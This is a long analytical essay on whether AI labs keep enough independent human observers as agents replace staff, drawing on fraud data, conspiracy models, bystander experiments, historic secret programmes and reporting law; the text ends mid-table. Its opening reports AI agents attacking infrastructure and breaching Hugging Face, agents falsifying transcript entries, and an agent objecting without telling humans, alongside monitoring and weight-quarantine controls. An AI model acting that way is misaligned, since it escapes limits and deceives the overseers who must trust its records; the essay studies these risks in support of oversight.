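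Even so, testing can miss rare or hidden misbehavior. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without misbehaving, a lab can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than three of every 10,000 similar situations. At a million tasks a day, that could still mean up to 300 incidents daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the real work, and a hidden instruction might go undetected unless a test happened to trigger it.

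OpenAI provides the best evidence for the optimistic view. It later found that running a model with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the main model's weights, which is a way to suspend every copy at once. Employers have no equivalent way to stop a group of human conspirators.

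These are the company's own findings about an incident it already understood, and its review used monitoring it had improved with that hindsight. It also had many of these safeguards in July but hadn't applied them to these tests. An agent's records aren't always reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, although the changes they saw were all small trials. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

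Labs could watch agents more closely than they watch people, but monitoring costs money and someone has to act on the results. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, mostly to have AI analyse about 1,300 transcripts and the message board. On a team cut from 40 people to 10, each engineer is responsible for many more agents, and fewer people are left to follow up a warning sign like the one OpenAI's staff saw in May.

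## What many independent insiders add to oversight

When agents take over most of a team's work, fewer people are left to disagree about what they see. Critics of small teams think labs need that disagreement. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Insiders can see things that outsiders can't.
2. People differ in what they notice and in what they will tolerate.
3. It is harder to hide something from many people than from a few.
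4. So if a lab lets fewer people see its conduct, a danger or an abuse is more likely to stay hidden.

The conclusion applies to cuts in visibility, not to cuts in custody.

Extra observers help against accidents because a larger group is more likely to include someone who reads the transcript showing, for example, that a model cheats on its safety tests. They also help against abuses, since an executive who knows about the cheating and wants to keep it quiet has to deceive, persuade or frighten each additional observer.

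The claim that insiders see more is hard to dispute. An outsider can test a released model but can't sit in the meeting where managers decide that a failed test doesn't matter. The claims about variety and concealment are less certain because both assume that the insiders are fairly independent of one another.

### When ten people count as ten observers

Observers are independent to the extent that what keeps one from noticing or reporting a problem doesn't affect the others. This depends largely on whether they have different managers, knowledge, incentives and outside options.

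Many people take a concern to their supervisor first, so if ten people have the same supervisor, one dismissive supervisor can stop all ten complaints. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, collects cases from its members every two years. In its *Occupational Fraud 2026*, 32% of the whistleblowers who went to a person rather than a hotline first told their direct supervisor, more than told anyone else.

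People with the same training and data tend to miss the same things. A security engineer might notice a deleted log, while a specialist in model behaviour might notice test scores that look too good. But their knowledge also has to overlap. If ten people each see only a tenth of a project, they are independent in a sense, but none of them may see enough to recognise a problem.

Incentives can give a whole staff the same interests. If most employees hold shares in the lab, they all lose money when a scandal delays a release. How much an employee risks by quarreling with an executive also depends on their outside options. A researcher with savings and three job offers risks less than a colleague whose visa depends on the job.

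Suppose that each of ten people has a 20% chance of speaking up about an abuse. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is 89%. Now suppose that they all depend on one executive, who half the time makes it clear that nobody should raise the matter, and they all obey. The rest of the time, each has a 40% chance of speaking up. Each person's overall chance is still 20%, but the chance that anyone speaks up falls to about 50%, which three independent people would almost match. Hiring another hundred people under the same executive wouldn't raise it above 50%, because half the time they would all stay silent.

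A small cleared team is likely to be less independent than its size suggests. An executive choosing ten people for a secret project will probably choose people who already believe in it, and all ten will know they owe their places to that executive. But a department of 500 can have the same problem if everyone's promotion depends on one person. A lab could therefore lose more oversight by moving a group of 40 under one manager than by halving the group.

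### Who exposes corporate fraud

Nobody has published comparable data on who exposes misconduct at AI labs. Data on corporate fraud are a reasonable substitute because fraud cases also involve technical records, confidential decisions and managers with a reason to hide bad news.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They took the cases from shareholder lawsuits, after removing those that looked frivolous. For each case, they read about 800 news articles to find out who had first revealed the problem. They then excluded most of the cases that the companies' own governance had revealed, such as those that emerged after a change of management, which left 152 cases.

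Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets | 7% |

Employees probably deserve more credit than Dyck and colleagues gave them. When a newspaper broke a story without naming a source, they credited the newspaper, although an employee may have tipped it off. They also credited whoever set events in motion. For Enron, that was the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the executive widely known as the company's whistleblower.

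The results support the claim that insiders see more. Actors with inside information were 15 percentage points more likely to expose a given fraud than those without it. But this advantage disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements, and the media's share of detections rose to almost a quarter. The researchers attribute this to outsiders' willingness to investigate when the stakes are high enough. An AI lab's worst misconduct might attract similar effort, but a journalist investigating a listed company can start from its published accounts, and a model that the lab uses only internally has no equivalent.

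The table also supports the claim about variety, because no single group caught even a fifth of the frauds. Auditors have access to the books and a professional duty to check them, yet they exposed only about one in ten. A lab that relied on one small, expert safety team would be taking a risk similar to relying on auditors alone to catch fraud.

Incentives also mattered. In healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim 15% to 30% of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Employees elsewhere probably also knew about fraud but kept quiet, since healthcare companies don't obviously have more observant staff. Of the employees whom the press named, 82% said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. A lab that wants to hear about problems might therefore gain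 more from changing what happens to the people who report them than from adding observers.

ACFE analysed 2,402 more recent frauds, which its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they helped uncover roughly a quarter of all the frauds.

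These were mostly frauds against the employer, such as stealing stock or submitting false invoices, which management usually wants to know about. A lab's leaders might not want to know that they have broken their own safety policy. Dyck and colleagues studied cases in which companies allegedly misled their investors, so their findings are a closer comparison.

ACFE's figures on senior staff are more relevant. A typical fraud by an ordinary employee lasted eight months, while one by an owner or executive lasted 23. Companies dismissed 75% of the employees but only 52% of the owners and executives, and 12% of the owners and executives received no punishment at all. Executives may be better at hiding fraud because they can override controls. But one would also expect this pattern if the people able to see an executive's conduct depended on that executive.

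In data from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), frauds lasted a median of 12 months whether they had one perpetrator, two, or three or more. This seems to contradict the claim that secrets are harder to keep in larger groups, but perpetrators profit from silence and can help one another get around controls. The oversight argument is about people who can see misconduct without taking part in it, and the ACFE doesn't count them.

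Neither study measures how many people could have noticed each fraud. Both leave out frauds that nobody discovered, and Dyck and colleagues also miss those that companies corrected quietly. The studies are good evidence that employees matter and that rewards affect whether they speak up, but they can't show how much oversight a company loses when it goes from 40 observers to 10. The data on insider theft have a similar gap.

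### How long can a group keep a secret?

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models how long a secret lasts depending on how many people know it. The paper aimed to show that supposed plots, such as a faked moon landing, would have needed too many people to stay hidden. Its model resembles the formula for theft, except that p is the yearly chance that one person exposes the secret, deliberately or by accident. If N people know, the group's yearly rate of exposure is φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − e^(−φt).

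Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. He assumed that each had reached at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out, and he used generous estimates of how many people knew.

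The PRISM and Tuskegee cases both gave an exposure rate of about four in a million per person per year, and the FBI case gave a rate about 60 times higher. Using the lowest rate, Grimes calculated that keeping the chance of exposure below 5% would limit a secret to 2,531 people over five years, or 251 people over 50 years.

A lab may only need to keep a secret for a year or two, and over that period the formula gives very different results depending on the rate. This weakens it as proof that large groups can't keep secrets, which is how people often cite it.

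| People who know | Chance of exposure within two years, lowest rate | Chance of exposure within two years, highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 40 | 0.03% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 35% |
| 5,300 | 4% | 77% |

At the lowest rate, a company as large as Anthropic could probably keep a secret for two years even if every employee knew it, but at the highest rate it probably couldn't. For a team of 10 or 40, exposure is unlikely at either rate. If the model is anywhere near right, the main loss from shrinking a small team is probably the objections that people would have raised inside the lab, since the chance of a leak was already tiny.

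The rates are doubtful. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes used only secrets that came out, so the sample could make secrets look harder to keep than they are. Grimes also counted the whole staff of an institution, although perhaps only a small fraction knew. He did this to get a low value of p, but it makes the rate a poor guide to projects where the number of people who know is very different from the number on the payroll. The Tuskegee figures also depend on the start date. Grimes began in 1947, when doctors were withholding an effective treatment, but researchers began deceiving the subjects in 1932.

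Another assumption in the model is that one leak is enough, but Hagen gives several examples where it wasn't. In 2006, seven years before Snowden's leak, a technician at AT&T described the company's cooperation with the National Security Agency, and little changed. Frederic Whitehurst, the FBI scientist who exposed the forensic tests, had written hundreds of letters to his superiors. Snowden succeeded partly because he had documents. This is a problem for labs that separate visibility from custody, because an employee who can see a model misbehave but can't copy anything may be unable to prove it.

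Another of Hagen's sources, the philosopher M Dentith, noticed that the people who exposed these three secrets weren't conspirators. They worked in or for the institutions, found out what was going on and objected. Dentith meant this as a criticism of Grimes, who had set out to measure leaks by conspirators. But it also fits the oversight argument, because it suggests that the insiders who matter most are those who have enough access to discover a plot but aren't part of it.

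A separate mistake affects the model's results for shrinking groups. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment by nmrqip (2016) on the journal's website, points out that the modelled chance of exposure rises and then falls as conspirators die or leave. That can't be right, because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. The mistake doesn't affect results for groups of constant size, including those in the table. Grimes accepted the point, and a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, instead adds up the changing risk over time. As with the theft formula, a lab that cuts its staff has to keep counting the people who left.

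Despite these criticisms, Hagen agrees that a larger conspiracy is more likely to be exposed, other things being equal. So it is fairly safe to say that adding people raises the risk of exposure, but almost nothing is known about how much.

### When more observers report less

In a large group, everyone may wait for someone else to act. If this effect is strong enough, adding observers makes silence more likely, and a small team would be the better overseer.

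Game theorists study this as the volunteer's dilemma. A group of n people all know about a problem. If at least one person reports it, everyone gains b, but whoever reports it loses c, which is smaller than b. If only one person knows, that person will always report, since b − c is greater than zero.

Suppose there are n people, with n at least two, and each stays silent with probability q. Reporting gives a person b − c. Staying silent gives b if anyone else reports, which has probability 1 − qⁿ⁻¹. In the symmetric equilibrium, where everyone behaves alike and nobody can gain by changing, the two expected payoffs are equal, so qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b. The chance that all n people stay silent is qⁿ, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

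If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, this chance is 4% for two people and about 17% for ten. It keeps rising as the group grows but never exceeds c/b, which here is 20%. This limits the harm from adding people, and a lab can lower the limit by reducing the cost of reporting.

The formula assumes that everyone has noticed the problem, which contradicts the oversight argument's claim that this won't happen in a small group. The dilemma changes if each person has only some independent chance of noticing and doesn't know who else has noticed. Someone who sees a subtle problem then has good reason to think that nobody else will report it. The table shows the chance that nobody reports, with the cost still at a fifth of the benefit.

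| People with visibility | Everyone notices | Each has a 10% chance of noticing | Each has a 1% chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 4% | 81% | 98% |
| 10 | 17% | 35% | 90% |
| 40 | 19% | 19% | 67% |
| 200 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Cutting a team from 40 people to 10 slightly lowers the chance that nobody reports an obvious problem. For a problem that one person in ten would notice, the same cut raises that chance from 19% to 35%. If only one person in a hundred would notice the problem, even 40 observers will usually miss it. On these assumptions, a lab gains almost nothing by going beyond about 16 observers for a one-in-ten problem or about 160 for a one-in-a-hundred problem. Beyond those sizes, people start relying on one another to report, and only making reporting less burdensome helps.

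The model also assumes that people decide once, at the same moment and without talking to each other, and that a single report solves the problem. These assumptions don't fit a lab well. Employees talk to each other and can sign a joint letter, which spreads the burden of reporting and makes the complaint harder to dismiss. A second report also helps when managers might ignore the first.

The most important mismatch is that everyone in the model has the same costs and values, while the oversight argument depends on people being different. A larger group is more likely to include someone who is about to leave anyway, or who couldn't live with staying silent, and that person will report regardless of what the others do.

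Experiments support part of the theory. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested it in a laboratory with groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but groups with no volunteer became rarer as size increased, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. A plausible reason is that people don't calculate exactly. If each of 50 people has a 5% chance of volunteering on impulse, the chance that nobody does is about 8%.

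The best-known experiment on bystanders, by the psychologists Darley and Latané in 1968, suggests that the two effects can roughly cancel out. Students sat in separate rooms, talking over an intercom to what were actually recorded voices, one of which seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four. If real listeners had acted independently at those rates, the chance that nobody helped would have been about 15% with one listener, 14% with two and 16% with five.

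A seizure is easy to recognise, and getting help takes a student little effort and carries little risk. Reporting an employer could end a career, so people at a lab might hold back more. But dangers at a lab are usually also much harder to spot, which favours having more observers. The volunteer's dilemma is a good reason to give particular people a duty to report, so that each knows the job is theirs, but a weaker reason to have fewer people looking.

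### Small groups in control of advanced AI

The companies in the corporate cases couldn't operate without most of their staff, but an AI lab might eventually be able to. If agents can do the research and engineering, the people most likely to stay involved are executives, a few research directors and perhaps some government officials. This reduction could happen even if no one wants to avoid scrutiny, because human researchers are expensive and a lab that includes them in every decision may fall behind one that doesn't.

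An executive could secretly try to make the lab's model favour the executive's own interests when it advises governments or companies. Today that would probably require help from the people who prepare training data, run the training and test the result. Any of them might refuse or ask what the change is for. If AI agents did all this work and followed the executive's instructions, the executive might not need to persuade anybody.

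A leader could also do great harm through an honest mistake. Someone convinced of a bad plan for controlling a very capable model would ordinarily have to defend it to colleagues who understood the technical details. An AI agent might agree too readily, or object without telling any human, as seems to have happened in the Hugging Face attack. Human teams suffer from groupthink too, but the worse the plan, the more likely at least one knowledgeable colleague is to object.

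Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply similar reasoning to entire countries in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could replace them would remove this check, especially if the systems were loyal to one leader or if only a small group had access to the most capable ones. In this argument, a country is protected partly because seizing power takes many people. Similarly, an employee who can't prove anything to a regulator can still constrain a lab by refusing to do the work, but only if the lab needs that employee.

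*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, focuses on models that labs use internally. It warns that a lab could automate its research, improve its models very quickly and accumulate enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed. Its other main concern is that a model might covertly pursue its own goals while doing that research.

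Stix and colleagues recommend both tighter access and more oversight. Labs would restrict who can use the most advanced internal models, possibly with security clearances for some tiers. A technical team and a separate board would supervise internal use, and the lab would share test results and safety measures with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. The board's value would depend heavily on who appoints it. If its members owe their positions to the chief executive, they may add less to oversight than a few engineers in different departments who don't.

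Practical constraints limit how secretive a lab could be. Training and running advanced models takes huge data centres, which are visible from space, and the money to build them usually comes from investors who want to see products. But a data centre looks much the same whether it is serving customers or running thousands of research agents. An employee who announced that the lab's AI had begun to improve itself might also struggle to be believed, because people in the industry often make dramatic claims.

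Automation could instead increase the number of people overseeing a lab. If each researcher becomes more productive, the lab may have reason to hire more of them, at least for a while. When agents take over engineering work, the lab could also reassign some of the engineers to check those agents, using other AI systems to help them read the records. Thirty former engineers doing this full time might notice more than they did when oversight was a side effect of their work. They would be much less useful if they all reported to the executive whose project they were checking.

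## What past secret programmes show about compartments

An organisation can hide what it is doing from most of its staff without reducing their number. Compartmentation means dividing a secret into separate parts and admitting people to each part by name, only when their work requires it. Someone has to control each list, and the people on it may not discuss the information with anyone who isn't.

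A secret programme can therefore have a very large workforce in which very few people know what the work is for. This matters for the claim that having many insiders makes concealment difficult, because people can't object to something they don't know about. The table compares three secret government programmes of very different sizes.

| Programme | People who worked on it | People who knew the whole | Time before the public knew |
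|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 125,000 at its peak | One, by a common account | Three years |
| US warrantless surveillance after 2001 | Classified | Not public, but very few lawyers | Four years |
| Soviet biological weapons | More than 60,000 | Four officials in 1990 | 17 years after the treaty banning them took effect |

### The Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942. According to the Nuclear Museum, he was the only person who knew about the entire project. Workers learned only what their jobs required and could discuss it only with designated supervisors. Nobody could travel between sites without his permission. Groves wrote in his memoir that each member understood "his part in our total effort — that, and nothing more" (quoted by the history blog Isegoria, 2025).

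People can know a secret project's purpose without knowing the whole project. Most scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, knew what they were building, but most of the tens of thousands of people who enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know what it was for.

Few people above Groves knew much either. *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview (Part 3)*, from Voices of the Manhattan Project, records that the project's money was part of the regular War Department budget and that the department's budget officer knew the secret. In a 1965 interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Groves said that as far as he knew, President Roosevelt heard about the project only through the science administrator Vannevar Bush and the presidential aide Harry Hopkins. Harry Truman got a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945, by which time Soviet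 intelligence had been receiving reports from Los Alamos for months.

Those reports came from people with very different jobs. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived with the British team, worked on the theory of the plutonium bomb and gave the Soviets a detailed description of it. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, volunteered information about the same design. David Greenglass, an army machinist who made parts for it, passed on rough sketches through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Historians have since identified a fourth spy at the laboratory, Oscar Seborer. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American plutonium design.

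Los Alamos had only a small share of the project's workforce, so four spies was a high number. It also had the weakest compartments. The scientists had rebelled against them, and Groves had given way to the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, who insisted on weekly colloquia where staff could discuss one another's problems. The leaks can reasonably be blamed in part on this weakness. Greenglass had no need to understand the bomb, and tighter rules might well have limited what he picked up from colleagues. But Fuchs worked on the most valuable part of the design, so even the strictest need-to-know rule would have given him most of what he passed on.

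The scientists complained that compartments also slowed the work. The physicist Leo Szilard told a Senate committee in 1945 that they had delayed the bomb by about 18 months, because nobody could put together facts held in different compartments. Szilard wasn't a neutral witness. In another interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Groves recalled a warning that Szilard wanted scientists to run the project and would bitterly oppose military control. Groves himself thought compartments kept people focused on their own jobs. The size of any delay is unknown, because nobody can rerun the project without compartments.

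There is better evidence that compartments hid a danger. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that a colleague from Los Alamos visited Oak Ridge and found workers handling uranium solutions in ways that could have started a nuclear chain reaction. Oak Ridge had thousands of observers, but those handling the uranium didn't know enough about it to recognise the danger, so they couldn't have reported it. Feynman went to explain the risk, with instructions to say that Los Alamos couldn't take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff knew how the material behaved. The plant then changed its procedures.

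Secrecy also protected an abuse. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to study how the body excretes it, almost always without meaningful consent. Most Americans learned of this only in 1993. The doctors knew what they were doing, so more knowledge inside the compartment would not have stopped them, but people outside it, including the patients, might have stopped them if they had known.

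Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined Los Alamos because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In late 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned the attempt, and he left. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going, so his departure prompted no argument among those who stayed. Rotblat later wrote that most of his colleagues had other reasons to continue, such as scientific curiosity or the hope of ending the war with Japan, so an open resignation might not have persuaded many of them.

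About 70 scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition in July 1945 against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. Groves's office delayed it, and Truman did not see it before the bombing. The scientists knew the purpose of their work and were willing to object, but they could reach the president only through the people whose plans they were questioning.

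### One lawyer for a surveillance programme

In October 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some communications into and out of the United States without a court order. Officials joined the programme's compartment by being "read in", which meant getting approval, receiving a briefing and usually signing a nondisclosure agreement. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), written by the inspectors general (internal watchdogs) of five agencies, explains in detail what happened to legal review when very few people had been read in, though it does not give the total number admitted.

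Before May 2003, the White House gave only three people in the Justice Department, apart from FBI staff, access to the programme: John Yoo, who wrote the legal opinions; Attorney General John Ashcroft; and James Baker, an intelligence lawyer. Yoo's supervisor didn't know about the programme. Ashcroft gained access on the day he approved the first authorisation. When he later asked to bring in his deputy and chief of staff, the White House refused.

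Colleagues in Yoo's office normally reviewed its opinions rigorously, but no one else there could read his opinions on this programme. Yoo argued that Congress had not clearly restricted the president's power to conduct this kind of surveillance. He left out a provision of the surveillance law that allows 15 days of surveillance without a warrant after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress had thought about wartime and set a limit. He also left out the leading Supreme Court case on a president's wartime powers, and described some of the programme's activities inaccurately.

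When Yoo resigned, the White House chose another Justice Department lawyer, Patrick Philbin, to take over. Philbin persuaded the vice president's lawyer to let Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the office, into the programme. The two soon found the problems in Yoo's opinions. In March 2004 the department refused to certify the programme, and Bush renewed it anyway. Several senior officials, including the director of the FBI, prepared to resign. Within a week, Bush agreed to change or stop the activities that the department considered unlawful. Ashcroft later wrote that he had misunderstood what some of them were when he certified them for more than two years.

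The Justice Department's inspector general called the reliance on one lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate". The White House's controls had kept the department from doing its job, and the mistakes were discovered when more lawyers joined.

However, this is not really evidence for having many insiders. The head of the NSA had explained the programme to 80 or 90 of his staff at the start. He said that the attorney general's signature assured him it was lawful, and the agency's lawyers agreed. Officials also held 17 briefings for members of Congress and their staff before the press revealed the programme. All these people could reasonably assume that the Justice Department had reviewed it properly. Because of the compartments, most of them couldn't have known that the review was largely one man's opinion.

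The correction started with two lawyers. Philbin's part in it also weakens the concern that people chosen by management will approve whatever management wants, since the White House itself had picked him. He had the training to spot a bad argument and the standing to say so. Adding a few such people reduces security very little. If each person has, for illustration, a 0.1% chance of stealing in a given year, going from 90 people to 93 raises the yearly chance of at least one theft from 8.6% to 8.9%.

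The inspectors general don't describe any leak of the programme to a foreign power. The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005. One of its sources was Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who had never been read in. He had noticed that certain surveillance cases received unusual treatment and worked out that something was being kept from the court. His case shows that people who work near a compartment can become suspicious even when they don't know what it contains.

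### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest evidence that size does not prevent concealment. The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of it in 1971, four years before a treaty banning such weapons came into force with the Soviet Union as a party. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) counts 40 to 50 facilities, many of them belonging to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation.

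Most estimates of the workforce come from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head. Testimony published by the Federation of American Scientists puts the total at more than 60,000 people in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*, Alibek (1999) said he had been responsible for about 32,000 of them. Other researchers dispute some of his claims, including one about putting anthrax on intercontinental missiles, but they don't dispute that the programme was very large.

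Slides from CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, describe how the Soviet biological weapons programme kept its secret. Each institute in Biopreparat, which was part of the programme, had two cover stories. Outsiders heard that the institute did civilian research, which was true of about 15% of the work. Many staff heard that it developed defences against biological weapons. Only people with a special "F clearance" officially knew that it developed the weapons themselves. At Vector, an institute that studied viruses, 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance. In 1990 only four people in the Soviet leadership, including Mikhail Gorbachev, knew everything about the programme.

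Unofficially, many more people must have understood what the work was for. Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the programme, said that only a baby could have failed to see it. Alibek and Handelman (1999) recall in *Biohazard* that a smoking break with colleagues could be more informative than a month of memos. Alibek's superiors warned him to be careful around junior staff, and he never discussed his work with his driver, though he assumed the man had drawn his own conclusions.

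Scientists could understand the work without knowing that it was illegal. Biopreparat scientists said later that nobody had told them about the treaty. The newspaper Pravda reported that the treaty had come into force but didn't print the articles that set out the ban. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) adds that scientists had to attend briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them the United States was doing the same thing. Some found the briefings crude, but they had no way to check the claim. Scientists at the military institutes did know about the treaty, and heard the same justification for ignoring it.

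The first senior defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect. That delay gives a rough test of Grimes's model, in which a secret is more likely to come out the more people know it. If all 60,000 people count as knowing, the model gives a 96% chance of exposure over those years even at Grimes's lowest rate. If F clearances were as rare everywhere as at Vector, only about 430 people officially knew, and the chance falls to 2.5% at the same rate, or 76% at his highest. The military institutes probably informed more of their staff than Vector did, so 430 is likely too low. But the result depends far more on how many people understood the secret than on how many worked in the programme.

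The programme also survived a fatal accident. In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. For over a decade, Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth and protested several times but couldn't prove its case.

Pasechnik directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, and Alibek, who defected in 1992, was Biopreparat's second-highest official. The people who finally exposed the programme were insiders with information that foreign governments could use. Their knowledge still had limits. Zilinskas noted in an earlier article that former insiders had described only the supposedly civilian part of the programme, and that the larger military part remained mostly unknown.

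Exposure didn't quickly stop the work either. The United States and Britain decided to settle the matter quietly. Their leaders and diplomats raised it with Soviet leaders as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Gorbachev kept denying it. Russia admitted the programme in 1992, under American pressure.

Compartments also weakened control within the Soviet government. Leitenberg concludes that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, the country's top leadership. When Alibek delivered a written denial for the foreign ministry to send to Britain and the United States, the deputy foreign minister said he knew none of it was true, but the denials continued. The programme built factories able to make thousands of tons of agents a year, yet Leitenberg finds no evidence of a weapon that could carry them to the continental United States. CISSM's slides describe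 a programme that may simply have run out of control, directed by a small group of officials whom nobody in the government oversaw.

### When people who need information don't have it

Compartments can also do harm when nobody is hiding anything improper. In January 2000 the CIA followed two members of al-Qaeda, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, to a meeting in Malaysia. It learned that Mihdhar had an American visa and, in March, that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The agency didn't put them on the government's watch list until August 2001. Three weeks later they helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

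In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission criticised need-to-know rules for assuming that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. The rules also discourage sharing, since officials may be punished for telling too many people but rarely for telling too few. The commission wanted agencies to weigh the risk of disclosure against the harm of withholding information from people who could use it. It also blamed poor management and confusion about the law for the failure to share information before the attacks.

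The problem recurred in the surveillance programme that followed the attacks. Its head later said that it would almost certainly have identified Mihdhar and Hazmi had it been running beforehand. But the Inspectors General found that, at the CIA, too many senior managers had been given access and too few of the analysts who might have acted on its reports. Some analysts received its intelligence without knowing where it came from.

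Wider sharing has risks too. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave the website WikiLeaks more than 250,000 diplomatic cables. Manning could read them because the government had made such material available to many more people after 2001. Most of the people with access probably didn't need to read cables from embassies all over the world, and a shorter access list would have prevented the leak.

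### How much carries over to a frontier lab

The Soviet case probably applies least to AI labs. A scientist who left Biopreparat to expose it had to flee the country, whereas a researcher who objects to a lab's conduct can resign and work for a competitor within a month. If a compartment has 40 members and eight leave each year, it will have 24 former members after three years, none of whom depends on the lab's managers for promotion. Labs also have no equivalent of the KGB, and journalists and courts can investigate them. A lab with thousands of informed employees would be unlikely to keep serious misconduct hidden for 14 years.

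Resignations help oversight only if the people who leave know what the programme is doing. Many people quit jobs at Oak Ridge during the war, but most couldn't have revealed the bomb because they had never heard of it. If a lab adopted the strict compartments proposed for algorithmic insights, its former employees might be able to describe only their own small part of the work. The ability to change jobs also weakens security, because people who take their concerns elsewhere also take their knowledge of the lab's methods.

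A rival that hires someone who knows about misconduct won't necessarily reveal it. The American and British governments had strong reasons to object to the Soviet programme, but they still kept quiet about what Pasechnik told them. A competing lab might also keep quiet, either to avoid scrutiny of its own practices or because it wants the new employee to keep its secrets too.

Competition between labs also makes the KGB's justification easy to adapt. A manager could tell a compartmented team that other labs have already dropped a certain safety test, so theirs must drop it too. Unlike Soviet scientists, AI researchers can sometimes check such claims with friends at other companies, but claims about a rival's unreleased model would be much harder to check.

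The surveillance case applies best to AI labs because it required only a leader who controlled the list and a reviewer whose work nobody else could read, not a police state or a vast workforce. A chief executive could create the same situation by letting one trusted person judge whether a secret model had passed its safety tests. Everyone else would see the approval and assume the review had been thorough. Senior Justice Department officials could force a change partly because their resignations would have caused a public scandal. A lab's head of safety might have similar influence, but a junior tester who is the only one to understand a problem probably wouldn't.

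Labs could copy the compromise the Manhattan Project made at Los Alamos, with a strong boundary around the whole site and fairly free discussion inside it. Scientists there worked quickly and knew enough to find one another's mistakes, but at least four spies got in. A lab would have to decide which kinds of information are worth sharing despite that risk. Safety test results are much better suited to wide sharing than training methods because they are less useful to a spy.

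Groves needed compartments because he couldn't build a bomb without many thousands of people he didn't want to tell about it. A lab whose AI agents do most of the work has less need for compartments, because it can leave employees out altogether. That might prevent leaks like the machinist's sketches, but it might also mean that no employee is in a position to notice something odd, as the lawyer did in the cases on his desk.

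## Confidentiality agreements and the law on reporting

An employee who notices something odd at a lab may have promised not to talk about it. Thousands of people can see a lab's conduct while contracts and secrecy laws leave very few of them free to tell an outsider. American law overrides many confidentiality agreements when someone reports lawbreaking to an official, but it offers much less protection to someone worried about a danger that is legal.

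### Four kinds of duty

People often call all of these promises "NDAs" (nondisclosure agreements), but a lab employee can owe four quite different duties.

| Duty | What it forbids | Who can enforce it | What it can't lawfully block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret confidentiality | Disclosing or using valuable information that the lab keeps secret | The lab, by suing; prosecutors, in cases of theft | A confidential report to an official or a lawyer about a suspected violation of law |
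| Non-disparagement | Criticising the lab, even truthfully and without revealing secrets | The lab, by suing or withholding a benefit | Reports to regulators and testimony; in California, also talk about conduct at work that seems unlawful |
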